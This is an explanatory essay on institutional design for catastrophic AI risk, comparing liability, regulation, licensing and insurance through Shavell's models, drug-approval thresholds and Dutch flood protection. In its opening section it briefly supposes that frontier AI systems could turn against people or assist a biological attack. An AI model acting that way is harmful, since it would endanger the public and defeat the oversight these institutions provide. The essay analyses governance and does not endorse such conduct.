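# How catastrophic stakes should change the tolerance for institutional failure in AI governance

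## Choosing between institutions that can fail

Societies rely on courts, regulators and insurers to control dangerous activities. Courts order firms to pay for harm, regulators set rules for how firms must behave, and insurers charge risky firms more or refuse to cover them. An institutional failure occurs when any of the three does not do the job for which society chose it. For example, regulators have approved medicines that injured patients, and they can also keep a good medicine from people who need it.

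In most fields, people tolerate some institutional failure. City inspectors miss some dirty kitchens, but cities do not close every restaurant as a result. AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, may have less room for error. Some researchers fear that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, could help someone carry out a biological attack or turn against people. A single failure of oversight might cost a trillion dollars, or far more. A government that takes this risk seriously could pay for a more reliable regulator, set several institutions to watch the same activity, or ban the activity until its developers show that it is safe. Economists and lawyers worked on versions of this problem long before AI, and much of what they know comes from studying floods, medicines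 and collapsing buildings.

### Four instruments

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm already done. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The threat of paying should make firms more careful, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count liability as partly preventive. Its great advantage is that it draws on what firms know about their own activities. Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, gives the example of a company that uses explosives to dig a tunnel. If the company must pay for every injury, it has good reason to weigh the dangers of blasting against the benefits, and it knows more about both than an official would. Courts also leave harmless activity mostly alone, since they step in only after something has gone wrong.

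That lateness is also a weakness. A court must wait for someone to sue, often long after the activity began, and its judges are generalists. The victims may be unable to prove their case. If radiation raises the cancer rate in a town, for example, nobody can tell whose cancers it caused. Posner thinks a class action on behalf of everyone exposed could solve this, at least in principle. The injurer may also not have enough money to pay damages.

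Safety regulation consists of rules on conduct, such as speed limits and building codes, that apply before any harm occurs. An agency can hire specialists, and it can enforce its rules with light penalties because the offence is only creating a risk. But simple rules leave out relevant circumstances, so a speed limit binds a skilled driver on an empty road as well as a poor driver in fog. Regulators also depend on the industry for information and may hope to work there later. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

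Prior approval, or licensing, is the strictest form of safety regulation because a firm may not start until an agency has agreed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way, whereas surgeons don't need permission for each operation and answer for their mistakes mainly in court. Posner's explanation is that a bad drug can injure millions of people while a bad operation injures one, and that an agency can review every new drug but could never review every operation. The drawbacks of prior approval are that compliance costs may soar, a valuable permit invites bribery, and safe products are delayed along with dangerous ones.

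Mandatory insurance can help prevent accidents as well as pay for them, because an insurer liable for the losses has a reason to inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more, and turn some away. But it also creates moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to take care when someone else bears its losses. Whether insurance makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls an overall gain in safety a "net regulatory effect" and expects it most for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders rather than customers, because the market does little to punish carelessness in those cases. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, proposes requiring a few large frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

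Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would regulate AI safety well, citing the record of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers assessed customers by questionnaire and based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. These problems were partly due to competition, since a demanding insurer would have lost clients to a more lenient one. A single specialised insurer would not have that problem. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because insurers have no AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas they had two decades of cyberattacks.

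Insurers can also err by refusing cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, reports that by April 2026 US state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A business that cannot operate without cover must give up the AI activity, even if it is safe. If the law required such cover, insurers' refusal would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for.

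### Missed dangers and false alarms

An institution can fail in two ways. It can miss a danger by letting a harmful activity through, or raise a false alarm by blocking or burdening a safe and useful one. For a given amount of evidence, reducing one kind of failure increases the other. An agency that refused every application would miss no dangers, but it would also block every safe and useful activity.

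Researchers have measured this trade-off best in drug approval. In a typical clinical trial, the statistical threshold gives a worthless drug a 2.5% chance of passing and a drug that works about a 20% chance of failing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients for different diseases. It estimates the harm from each error using data on the burden of disease in the United States, and makes the pessimistic assumption that worthless drugs have side effects. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form, the calculated threshold would give a worthless drug a 27.9% chance of passing. The chance would be 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

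So the same 2.5% is far too strict for one disease and too lax for another. A dying patient loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a useful one. Whether high stakes justify caution therefore depends on which error would do more harm. With AI, the fear is that missing a danger would do far more harm than needless caution, though people who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute how much more.

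### What greater reliability is worth

An institution's failure rate means little unless it is multiplied by the harm each failure does. Posner gives an example. Suppose the threat of lawsuits prevents 99 percent of building collapses, while the threat of prison prevents only 10 percent of drug offences. Although the courts do far better in the first case, the few remaining collapses may harm society more than all the remaining drug offences. If that harm also exceeds the cost of a building code, the code is justified.

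The multiplication is short. Say that an activity, if nobody supervises it, brings disaster with yearly probability p, that the disaster costs L, and that the institution in charge misses the danger with probability f. The expected loss per year is then

p·f·L

Suppose p is 1% and a government can cut f from 20% to 5% by spending an extra $1 billion a year. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the change saves an average of 1% × 15% × $10 billion, or $15 million a year, so nearly all of the extra spending is wasted. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the same change to the same institution saves an average of $15 billion a year. The spending breaks even if the disaster would cost about $667 billion.

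How far should the improvement go? That depends on the price of reliability. One convenient assumption is that an institution with failure rate f costs k·ln(1/f) a year, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a fixed sum of money. Every halving of the failure rate then costs the same, about 0.69k, whether it is from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The total yearly cost is

p·f·L + k·ln(1/f)

Lowering f by a small amount saves pL per unit and costs k/f per unit. The total is smallest where these are equal, which gives the best failure rate:

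f* = k/(pL)

With k at $1 billion and p at 1%, the best failure rate is 10% for a disaster of $1 trillion and 1% for a disaster of $10 trillion. For a disaster of $100 billion or less, the formula gives 100% or more, so this kind of institution is not worth having. The best failure rate is inversely proportional to the stakes, and the remaining expected loss is always k, here $1 billion a year. The institution's budget is only about $2.3 billion a year higher for the $10 trillion disaster than for the $1 trillion one.

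That cost is suspiciously low, and the assumed cost function is the reason. If the cost were c/f instead, with c another fixed sum, each halving of the failure rate would double the cost. The best failure rate would then be the square root of c/(pL), so stakes ten times as high would justify a failure rate only about three times lower.

The logarithmic version has a precedent in Dutch flood protection. After a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government asked how high its dikes should be. Van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) started from the finding that the yearly chance of a high tide above a given level shrinks by a constant factor with every extra bit of height. If each extra metre of dike height costs about the same, protection has the cost function above, and the best flood probability is inversely proportional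 to the damage. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* calculates a best flood probability of one in 125,000 per year for South Holland, where a flood would have cost 24.2 billion guilders and a metre of dike height 40.1 million. Politicians later settled on one in 10,000. The target should also become stricter as a country grows richer and has more to lose. Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006) corrected van Dantzig's formula so that the tolerable flood probability falls as the potential damage grows.

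Van Dantzig's calculation covered only water coming over the top of a dike. The soil in or under a dike can also give way before the water gets that high, and extra height does not help with that. Engineers built many river dikes to withstand water levels that occur once in 1,250 years, but a national study later estimated that such dikes often had around a one in 100 chance of failing each year because of weaknesses in the soil.

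Institutions may have a similar ceiling on reliability, which no budget can raise. Suppose that f cannot fall below 5%. In the example, the best possible regulator is already in place once the stakes reach $2 trillion. Beyond that point, spending more on the regulator does not help, and the expected loss grows with the size of the disaster, to $5 billion a year at $10 trillion and $50 billion a year at $100 trillion. The remaining options are to make the activity less dangerous, reduce its scale, add a second safeguard that fails for different reasons, or stop the activity. Liability may be worse still, because its failure rate rises with L, as a bigger disaster is more likely to exceed what the firm can pay.

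False alarms belong in the sum as well. If the institution wrongly blocks the activity with probability a, and blocking it loses a yearly benefit B, the full cost becomes

p·f·L + a·B + k·ln(1/f)

Suspicion might account for part of the earlier example's improvement, in which the regulator cuts its missed dangers from 20% to 5%. If its false alarms also rise from 10% to 20%, and the activity is worth $50 billion a year, the extra false alarms cost $5 billion a year. With the $1 billion of spending, the total is $6 billion, which raises the break-even point from $667 billion to $4 trillion. Reducing missed dangers through better evidence is therefore worth much more than reducing them by blocking more activity.

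### Three ways to decide

These comparisons require a value for p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities, and counts catastrophe from AI as a possible example. He thinks that total ignorance is rare and that a range is often enough. If experts agree only that p lies between 1% and 5%, the first break-even point above (without false alarms) lies between $133 billion and $667 billion. Anyone who expects a catastrophe to cause a loss of more than $667 billion should therefore pay for the better regulator, wherever p falls in that range.

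Expected value, the rule used in the calculations so far, selects the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. When not even a range of probabilities is available, decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret can be used instead. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a given situation is the gap between its result and the best result any option would give in that situation.

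Suppose an activity is worth $300 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of disaster. Under liability alone, a disaster year ends with a net loss of $1 trillion. Prior approval costs $100 billion a year in delay and false alarms, but the conditions it imposes limit the net loss in a disaster year to $200 billion. A ban that everyone obeys produces no gain or loss.

| Institution (figures in $ billion) | Harmless year | Disaster year | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
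|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 300 | −1,000 | 287 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prior approval | 200 | −200 | 196 | −200 | 200 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Liability is the best choice on expected value, a ban under maximin, and prior approval under minimax regret. If the disaster grows and approval still holds the loss to a fifth of what it would be under liability, the best choice on expected value changes from liability to approval at a loss of about $12 trillion, and to a ban at about $99 trillion. Under minimax regret, the change from approval to a ban comes much sooner, at $1.5 trillion. Under maximin, a ban is the best choice throughout, and would be even if the worst loss were one dollar.

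This last feature is why few people accept maximin as a general rule. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Maximin forbids it, which seems silly. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad cases, and how much they give up by avoiding it. His earlier *Maximin* (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

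Expected value is an average, so it is a sensible guide for someone who faces many similar risks, such as a car insurer. Van Dantzig doubted that a country faces enough comparable floods to rely on it. He used it anyway, mainly to keep the analysis simple, and then leaned toward cautious numbers. With the most unfavourable realistic value for every uncertain quantity, the dikes had to be 6.73 metres high. He thought that combination rather pessimistic and proposed about 6 metres.

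### Harm that nobody can undo

The analysis so far has treated disasters as differing only in how much money they cost. But some harms also leave no opportunity to do better next time. When a building collapses, the city finds the flaw and rewrites the building code. The failure rate f falls after each failure, so a society can begin with mediocre institutions and end up with good ones. Curl and Rozenshtein consider this learning the main merit of rules that respond to harm, but they favour prevention when the harm is hard or impossible to reverse, or comes too fast for anyone to respond.

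If the first disaster is irreversible, the institution can't improve by learning from it, so it has to be good enough beforehand. Small yearly risks also add up. If the yearly chance of a potential disaster (p) is 1% and the chance that the institution fails to stop it (f) is 20%, the chance that a disaster gets through is 0.2% in any one year but about 9.5% over fifty years. Cutting f to 5% at the outset reduces the fifty-year figure to about 2.5%, while making the same cut after the first disaster would be too late. This problem affects liability most, because liability requires survivors who can sue, a defendant who can pay and a functioning court.

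Van Dantzig faced a smaller version of the problem. He expected the loss from a flood to rise steadily with the area under water up to some unknown point, and then to jump, because the country would no longer have the means to reclaim the land. In the most extreme case, "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could not estimate the probability of this or the resulting loss, and he left it to the authorities to multiply the damage figure by whatever factor they thought right.

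False alarms are usually easier to repair. An agency can lift a ban or grant next year the licence that it refused this year, and people lose the benefit only in the meantime. This is a reason to lean toward delay when the other error is permanent, provided that somebody uses the delay to find out more. But the asymmetry does not always hold. Sunstein points out that delay in regulating can lead to many deaths, as in the coronavirus pandemic. A false alarm can also do permanent harm, as when a patient with pancreatic cancer dies while an effective drug waits for approval.

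## Shavell's model of courts and regulators

Courts and regulators fail for different reasons, and those reasons affect how the harm from failure grows with the stakes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, describes firms that might cause accidents and can spend money to make them less likely. In the model, courts fail because victims do not always sue and firms cannot always pay. The regulator fails because it does not know how dangerous each firm is.

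### How each institution falls short

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability that it causes an accident, and h the harm if it does. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The possible harm differs from firm to firm, and each firm knows its own. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

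The level of care is ideal when one more dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by one dollar. The more harm a firm could do, the more it should spend on care.

Suppose first that strict liability is the only control. The firm pays for an accident only if the victims sue, which happens with probability q, and it can never pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This is society's problem with a smaller harm in it. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two problems are identical and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. A more dangerous firm still takes more care than a safer one, but only until the harm equals its assets. Beyond that point it has nothing more to lose, and its care stops rising.

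A regulator can require care directly, so it does not matter whether the firm could pay or whether anyone would sue. But Shavell's regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry and cannot tell which firm is which. It has to set one standard, s, for all of them, and it minimises

s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is the average harm. The best standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend more than they should, which is a mild false alarm, and more dangerous firms spend less than they should, which is a missed danger.

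Regulation works better than liability when firms are similar, when lawsuits are rare, or when firms have few assets. Liability works better when firms differ a lot and most of them would have to pay for the harm they cause.

### When to use both

When regulation and liability are used together, a firm must meet the regulatory standard and also pay for any harm it causes. It takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that fear of lawsuits would produce, whichever is higher.

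Shavell found that the standard should usually be lower when firms also face liability than under regulation alone. Without liability, lowering the standard makes every firm less careful. With liability, only the safest firms cut back, because the threat of lawsuits keeps the others careful. The regulator can therefore require less of the safe firms without making the dangerous ones less careful. But if lawsuits are so rare or firms' assets so small that no firm would go beyond the standard, liability adds nothing and the standard should be the same as under regulation alone.

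Shavell illustrates this with firms whose possible harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The chance of an accident is

p(x) = e^(−0.1x)

so a firm that spends nothing is certain to have one, and every $6.93 of care halves the chance. Van Dantzig's dikes had the same kind of cost function. The ideal level of care is 10·ln(0.1h), which comes to $69.08 for the safest firm and $92.10 for the most dangerous. Under regulation alone, the best standard is the one that suits a harm of $55,000, or $86.12.

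Shavell then compares three combinations of assets and the probability of suit. He gives the best standards and identifies which institution does better. The other figures below are the average cost per firm above the ideal, calculated from his formulas.

| Assets and probability of suit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both | Best standard under joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $0.11 | $1.51 | $0.11 | $70 |
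| $70,000 and 65% | $1.56 | $1.51 | $1.42 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $4.83 | $1.51 | $1.51 | $86.12 |

Shavell reports that liability beats regulation at $80,000 and $70,000, and that regulation wins at $60,000. The $70,000 case is close to a tie, though, and his formulas put regulation about five cents ahead. Using liability and regulation together also helps most in that case. The $76 standard binds only firms that could do less than about $31,000 of harm, and lawsuits push the rest above it. At $60,000, no firm would go beyond $86.12, so liability is useless there.

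Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine liability with regulation, even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm has to guess how much care a court will demand. If it is only slightly unsure, it tends to take a little too much care. If it has almost no idea, a little extra care does not protect it much from liability, and it tends to take too little. A minimum standard corrects the shortfall but makes the excess worse. Kolstad and his co-authors expected firms to take too little care with new technologies such as genetic engineering. They also concluded that the standard should usually be below the ideal level of care, except where lawsuits have no chance of succeeding. They thought this might be true of a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but people suspect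 it of being catastrophic.

### Raising the stakes

Shavell's example stops at $100,000, but one can extend it to any amount of harm. The important quantity is the share of the true harm that a decision-maker takes into account. Call it r. For a firm under liability, r is q·min{h, y} divided by h. For a regulator that thinks the harm is half as large as it is, r is one half. The chance of an accident is then 1/r times the ideal chance, and the avoidable cost is

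10·(1/r − 1 + ln r)

A firm with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued for harm it causes acts as if it could do at most $72,000 of harm. If the harm would actually be $100,000, the firm spends $88.82 on care when it should spend $92.10, and the shortfall costs society about 60 cents.

If the harm is $100 million instead, the firm still spends $88.82, although it should spend $161.18. The chance of an accident is still one in 7,200, but the shortfall costs about $13,800. The court has not changed, since the victims are as likely to sue as before and the firm has the same assets. The harm is a thousand times larger, but the same failure costs roughly 23,000 times as much.

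Almost all of this comes from the limit on the firm's assets. If the firm could pay any sum, a 10% chance of escaping a lawsuit would cost society about six cents at any level of harm, and a court could correct for even that by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if injurers pay for a harm h only with probability q, setting damages at h/q makes their expected payment equal to the harm. But higher damages have no effect on a firm that could not pay the ordinary ones.

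As the potential harm grows, the cost of a regulator's mistakes rises much less than the cost of relying on liability. If the regulator sets the standard for a tenth of the true harm, the avoidable cost is about $67 per firm, whether the harm is $100,000 or $100 million. If it sets the standard for ten times the true harm, the cost is about $14. The regulator would have to underestimate a $100 million harm by a factor of about 1,400 to do as badly as liability.

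As with the dikes, the cost function makes risk easier to reduce than it may be in practice. If each halving of the risk doubled the cost of care, the cost of a tenfold underestimate would grow with the square root of the harm. Liability's shortfall would still grow roughly in proportion to the harm, so regulation would do better once the harm was large enough.

High stakes also undo the argument for a lenient standard, because such a standard relies on lawsuits to add to it, and that suits harms that firms can pay for. When every firm could do $100 million of harm and has only $80,000, the threat of lawsuits leads no firm to spend more than $88.82 on precautions, so the regulator has to require the full $161.18.

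### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses the same amount as if the harm had been $30,000, so they have no reason to care about the difference.

The result is too little care and too much dangerous activity. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even though it would have chosen another kind of plant if it had to bear the whole risk. Safety regulation addresses the lack of care but not the excess activity. A utility that follows every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so there may still be too many nuclear plants even if each one is run properly.

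The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable. In the numerical example, a firm with $80,000 would take the ideal level of care under a negligence rule until the possible harm reached about $196,000. Above that, being careful costs more than the firm expects to lose by being careless, so it goes back to spending $88.82 on care. A negligence rule therefore helps when the harm is two or three times what the firm can pay, but not when it is a thousand times.

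Shavell considers several remedies besides regulation. Courts can extend liability to parties that control the injurer, such as a parent company. Prosecutors can threaten managers with prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose. The state can require insurance, which works best if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is.

Regulators can also require a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude people whose activity is worth the risk. Suppose a chemical plant could do several million dollars of harm, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule that the owner must have $2 million would exclude poorer people who would be willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) proves that the best asset requirement in its model is always lower than the possible harm. For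 a trillion-dollar harm, requiring the full amount would be close to a ban.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. The industry would then have more to lose, and each company would have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But compensation would still be limited to the industry's combined assets.

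In 2025, Trout assessed how judgment-proof AI developers are by asking whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurance could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were extremely unlikely to fail to pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many of the startups plausibly would be unable to pay. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, and that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence did more to reduce care.

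That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. Even the largest companies in the world would be judgment-proof in a $10 trillion disaster. A developer that could pay $500 billion would take precautions as if the disaster would do only $500 billion of harm, a twentieth of the actual amount, even if it were certain to be sued. By Shavell's formula, it would leave the chance of disaster 20 times higher than the ideal.

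### Four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between the two institutions:

- whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

Shavell thought that society had mostly chosen sensibly between courts and regulators. Courts handle cases such as a homeowner cutting down a tree that hits the neighbour's garage. The homeowner knows more about the tree than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the homeowner can afford to pay for the damage. Nuclear accidents and cancer-causing chemicals have the opposite features, so regulators manage much of the risk.

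Liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because a regulator has to check even the firms that never have an accident. In Shavell's example, accidents happen about three times in 10,000. If each one led to $200 in legal costs, the average would be six cents per firm, and few inspections are that cheap. But this saving hardly matters when liability's shortfall costs $13,800.

For an AI catastrophe, developers' limited ability to pay clearly favors regulation. The chance of suit probably does too, since a disaster that many parties contributed to could be hard to trace to one developer. Knowledge is harder to assess, and much of the disagreement about AI liability is about it.

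### Where frontier AI strains the model

Shavell's basic model assumes that every firm knows how much harm it could do. In an extended version, part of the harm is known only to the regulator and may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The firms, which have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, assume that this part equals the average. The best standard to combine with liability is then $81 if they underestimate the danger and $70 if they estimate it correctly. If they overestimate it, no standard is needed. Firms' ignorance is therefore a further reason to regulate, as long as the regulator knows more than they do.

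AI developers probably know more about their systems than any regulator, but they still have much to discover. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to find those risks. Shavell's firms know their own h from the start, so liability cannot discourage them from investigating it in his model.

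Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan observes that plaintiffs who must prove negligence have a reason to investigate a company's safety practices. One of the first lawsuits over a chatbot alleges that OpenAI rushed the product to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI, but also wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are studying the risks properly.

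The model also assumes that the regulator knows the average harm, which nobody knows for frontier AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that regulators cannot verify companies' safety claims, and calls for much fuller safety documentation. Still, in the example, a tenfold underestimate of the harm did far less damage than a firm's inability to pay. A single standard also works badly when firms differ and the regulator cannot tell them apart, but only a handful of companies develop frontier systems, so an agency could study each one.

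Overestimating the danger is a bigger problem than it appears in the example. The $14 is money spent on unnecessary care. But if a developer can meet the standard only by withholding a useful system, the mistake deprives people of everything they would have gained from it. Shavell's model leaves out this loss because it assumes that all firms stay in business and that none of them produces benefits for outsiders.

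Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make errors, firms cannot predict what they will owe, and some avoid activities that would have done more good for society than for themselves. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes fully protect a firm from liability, and in other cases only reduce the penalty. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. Developers who joined a system of private oversight would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

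Protecting compliant developers from liability is the reverse of joint use. If a developer could pay for the harm, liability would give it a reason to take more care than the standard requires, and protection removes that reason. If the harm is far greater than its assets, liability would not have led a compliant developer to take more care anyway. Society therefore loses least from this protection when the potential harm is largest, provided that somebody sets the standard well and makes it strict enough.

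Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give tort law a secondary role in governing frontier AI and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Gabriel Weil disagrees. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without bearing them, and that liability addresses this directly. Shavell's model supports Weil only for harms that a developer's assets could cover, and Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to try to get past that limit.

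Liability may not make a developer more careful, even if it can pay the damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms, which build products on it. In one version, making the supplier liable does not change any firm's investment in safety, because the supplier raises its access fees to cover the cost.

At high stakes, the model's most important assumption may be that every firm obeys the standard. Shavell's own example casts doubt on his claim, made in a footnote, that imperfect enforcement would not change his analysis in an essential way. Suppose that one firm in a hundred ignores the standard, and that each firm could do $100 million of harm. With the standard but no liability, the firm that ignores it has no reason to spend anything on care, and an accident is certain. The average cost is $1 million per firm. With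 liability as well, that firm still spends $88.82 on care, and the average cost falls to about $138.

Few real firms would be certain to cause a disaster if they took no care, so the $1 million is an exaggeration. But the calculation shows that liability can be useful in a case where Shavell found no use for it. A firm that can lose only a small part of what it might destroy still has some reason to be careful when the inspector is not looking. How much this incentive helps depends on how well the courts resist pressure, since a firm rich enough to cause a catastrophe may also be rich enough to subvert them.

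## Railroads, factories and the turn from courts to regulators

Until late in the nineteenth century, the main remedy for Americans injured by a train or a factory machine was to sue. Between 1887 and 1917, state and federal agencies took over much of the courts' work on railroads, food, medicines and workplaces. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, explain the change by subversion, in which a firm spends money or influence to escape enforcement by a court or a regulator. They argue that large firms became able to subvert the courts after the Civil War, and that agencies were harder to subvert because they imposed smaller penalties.

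### Suing a large firm

An injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer had three defences: the worker had accepted the risks of the job, a fellow worker had caused the accident, or the injured worker had also been careless.

Bystanders also had trouble recovering their losses. In 1866, a New York court considered a fire that had spread from a railroad to several houses. It held the railroad liable only for the house next to the fire, a small part of the damage, partly because the full amount was more than any "private fortune" could meet.

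Large firms could also influence the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer cite accounts of Standard Oil bribing and intimidating witnesses. When the railroad magnates Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought for control of the Erie Railroad, each acquired his own judges and legislators. Firms could use legal methods too, such as hiring better lawyers, delaying trials and helping friendly judges win office.

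Glaeser and Shleifer report that about 40% of the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received nothing. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, give an average of about 43% across studies whose results ranged from 22% to 61%. The studies left out railroad workers.

This is weaker evidence of subversion than it seems. In surveys of accidents, employers were at fault in fewer than half, so courts that followed the rules exactly would have given most victims nothing. The size of the payments is stronger evidence. A family that won was entitled to the worker's lost earnings, but the average payment, counting the families that got nothing, was only about 56% of one year's pay. Most families settled out of court. A final decision could take four years, and witnesses who worked for the same employer were afraid to testify.

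The firms' main advantage in these cases was that they could afford to wait, and bribery probably played a small part. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, says that he and Kantor found little or no documented evidence that bribery was a significant problem in negligence suits. He also searched the *New York Times* index for 1900 to 1910 and found seven cases of judges facing charges of bribery or corruption, only two of which could be connected to workplaces.

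### The cost of escaping a penalty

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm of scale S can take precautions that cost C per unit of scale, or SC in total. The chance of an accident is P1 if the firm is careless and P2 if it is careful. The firm can also escape any penalty through subversion, which means making enforcement so unpleasant for a judge or an official that they give up. Subversion costs X, regardless of the firm's size.

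A penalty larger than X therefore has no more effect than a penalty of X. But a penalty also has to be large enough to make precautions worth their cost. A regulator that catches careless firms with probability p must set a fine F for which pF is at least SC. Under negligence, a careless firm pays only if it has an accident, so P1·F must be at least SC. Under strict liability, a careful firm also pays when it has an accident, and precautions save it only (P1 − P2)F. The smallest penalties that work are:

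- SC/p for regulation
- SC/P1 for negligence
- SC/(P1 − P2) for strict liability

Suppose that C is $1, p is 0.5, P1 is 0.1, P2 is 0.02 and X is $100.

| Scale of the firm | Smallest fine, regulation | Smallest penalty, negligence | Smallest penalty, strict liability | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 | $50 | $62.50 | All three |
| 9 | $18 | $90 | $112.50 | Regulation and negligence |
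| 20 | $40 | $200 | $250 | Regulation |
| 60 | $120 | $600 | $750 | Nothing |

Strict liability works up to a scale of 8, negligence up to 10 and regulation up to 50. Above that, nothing works.

Glaeser and Shleifer think American firms outgrew the courts in this way. An incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had assets above $20 million. Penalties had to grow with the firms, but the cost of subverting a judge did not grow nearly as much. In Shavell's model, by contrast, liability works better when firms are richer, because they can pay for more of the harm they cause.

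### What the model assumes

Regulation has an advantage only if p is greater than P1, meaning that inspectors catch careless firms more often than those firms have accidents. This is plausible for fire exits, which an inspector can count, but less certain for frontier AI, where experts still disagree about which precautions work. If p were 0.1 in the example, regulation would fail at the same scale as negligence.

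The model also includes some firms whose accidents no precaution can prevent. A regulator can't identify these firms, so it raises a false alarm by making them pay for useless precautions. Strict liability avoids this waste and gives the ideal result whenever it is enforceable. Negligence also gives the ideal result if these firms have accidents less often than firms that could take effective precautions but don't, because a court can then choose a penalty that makes precautions worthwhile only for firms that can prevent accidents. Otherwise, negligence wastes as much as regulation does and needs larger penalties.

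Regulation is better than doing nothing if precautions are worth their cost on average. Let a be the share of firms for which they are useless, and D the harm from an accident per unit of scale. The condition is

(1 − a)(P1 − P2)D > C

If precautions are useless for half the firms in the example, D must be more than $25. A catastrophic harm would pass this test easily, even if nearly all the precautions were wasted.

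Glaeser and Shleifer's argument depends more than they acknowledge on when a firm pays for subversion. They describe subversion as an investment that a firm makes before any accident, but their formulas fit a firm that pays X only when it faces a penalty. If the firm had to pay the $100 in advance, it would compare that sum with the cost of precautions. Strict liability would then work up to a scale of 80, and negligence and regulation would both work up to 100. The case for regulators over courts is therefore strongest when firms can wait until they are in trouble to subvert the law, as they can with delay and expensive lawyers, and weaker when they have to cultivate politicians for years beforehand.

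### Rare disasters need huge penalties

The harm D does not appear in the formulas for the smallest penalties. A more harmful accident makes enforcement harder only if it requires more expensive precautions. A disaster's rarity matters more, because a firm that pays less often must pay more each time.

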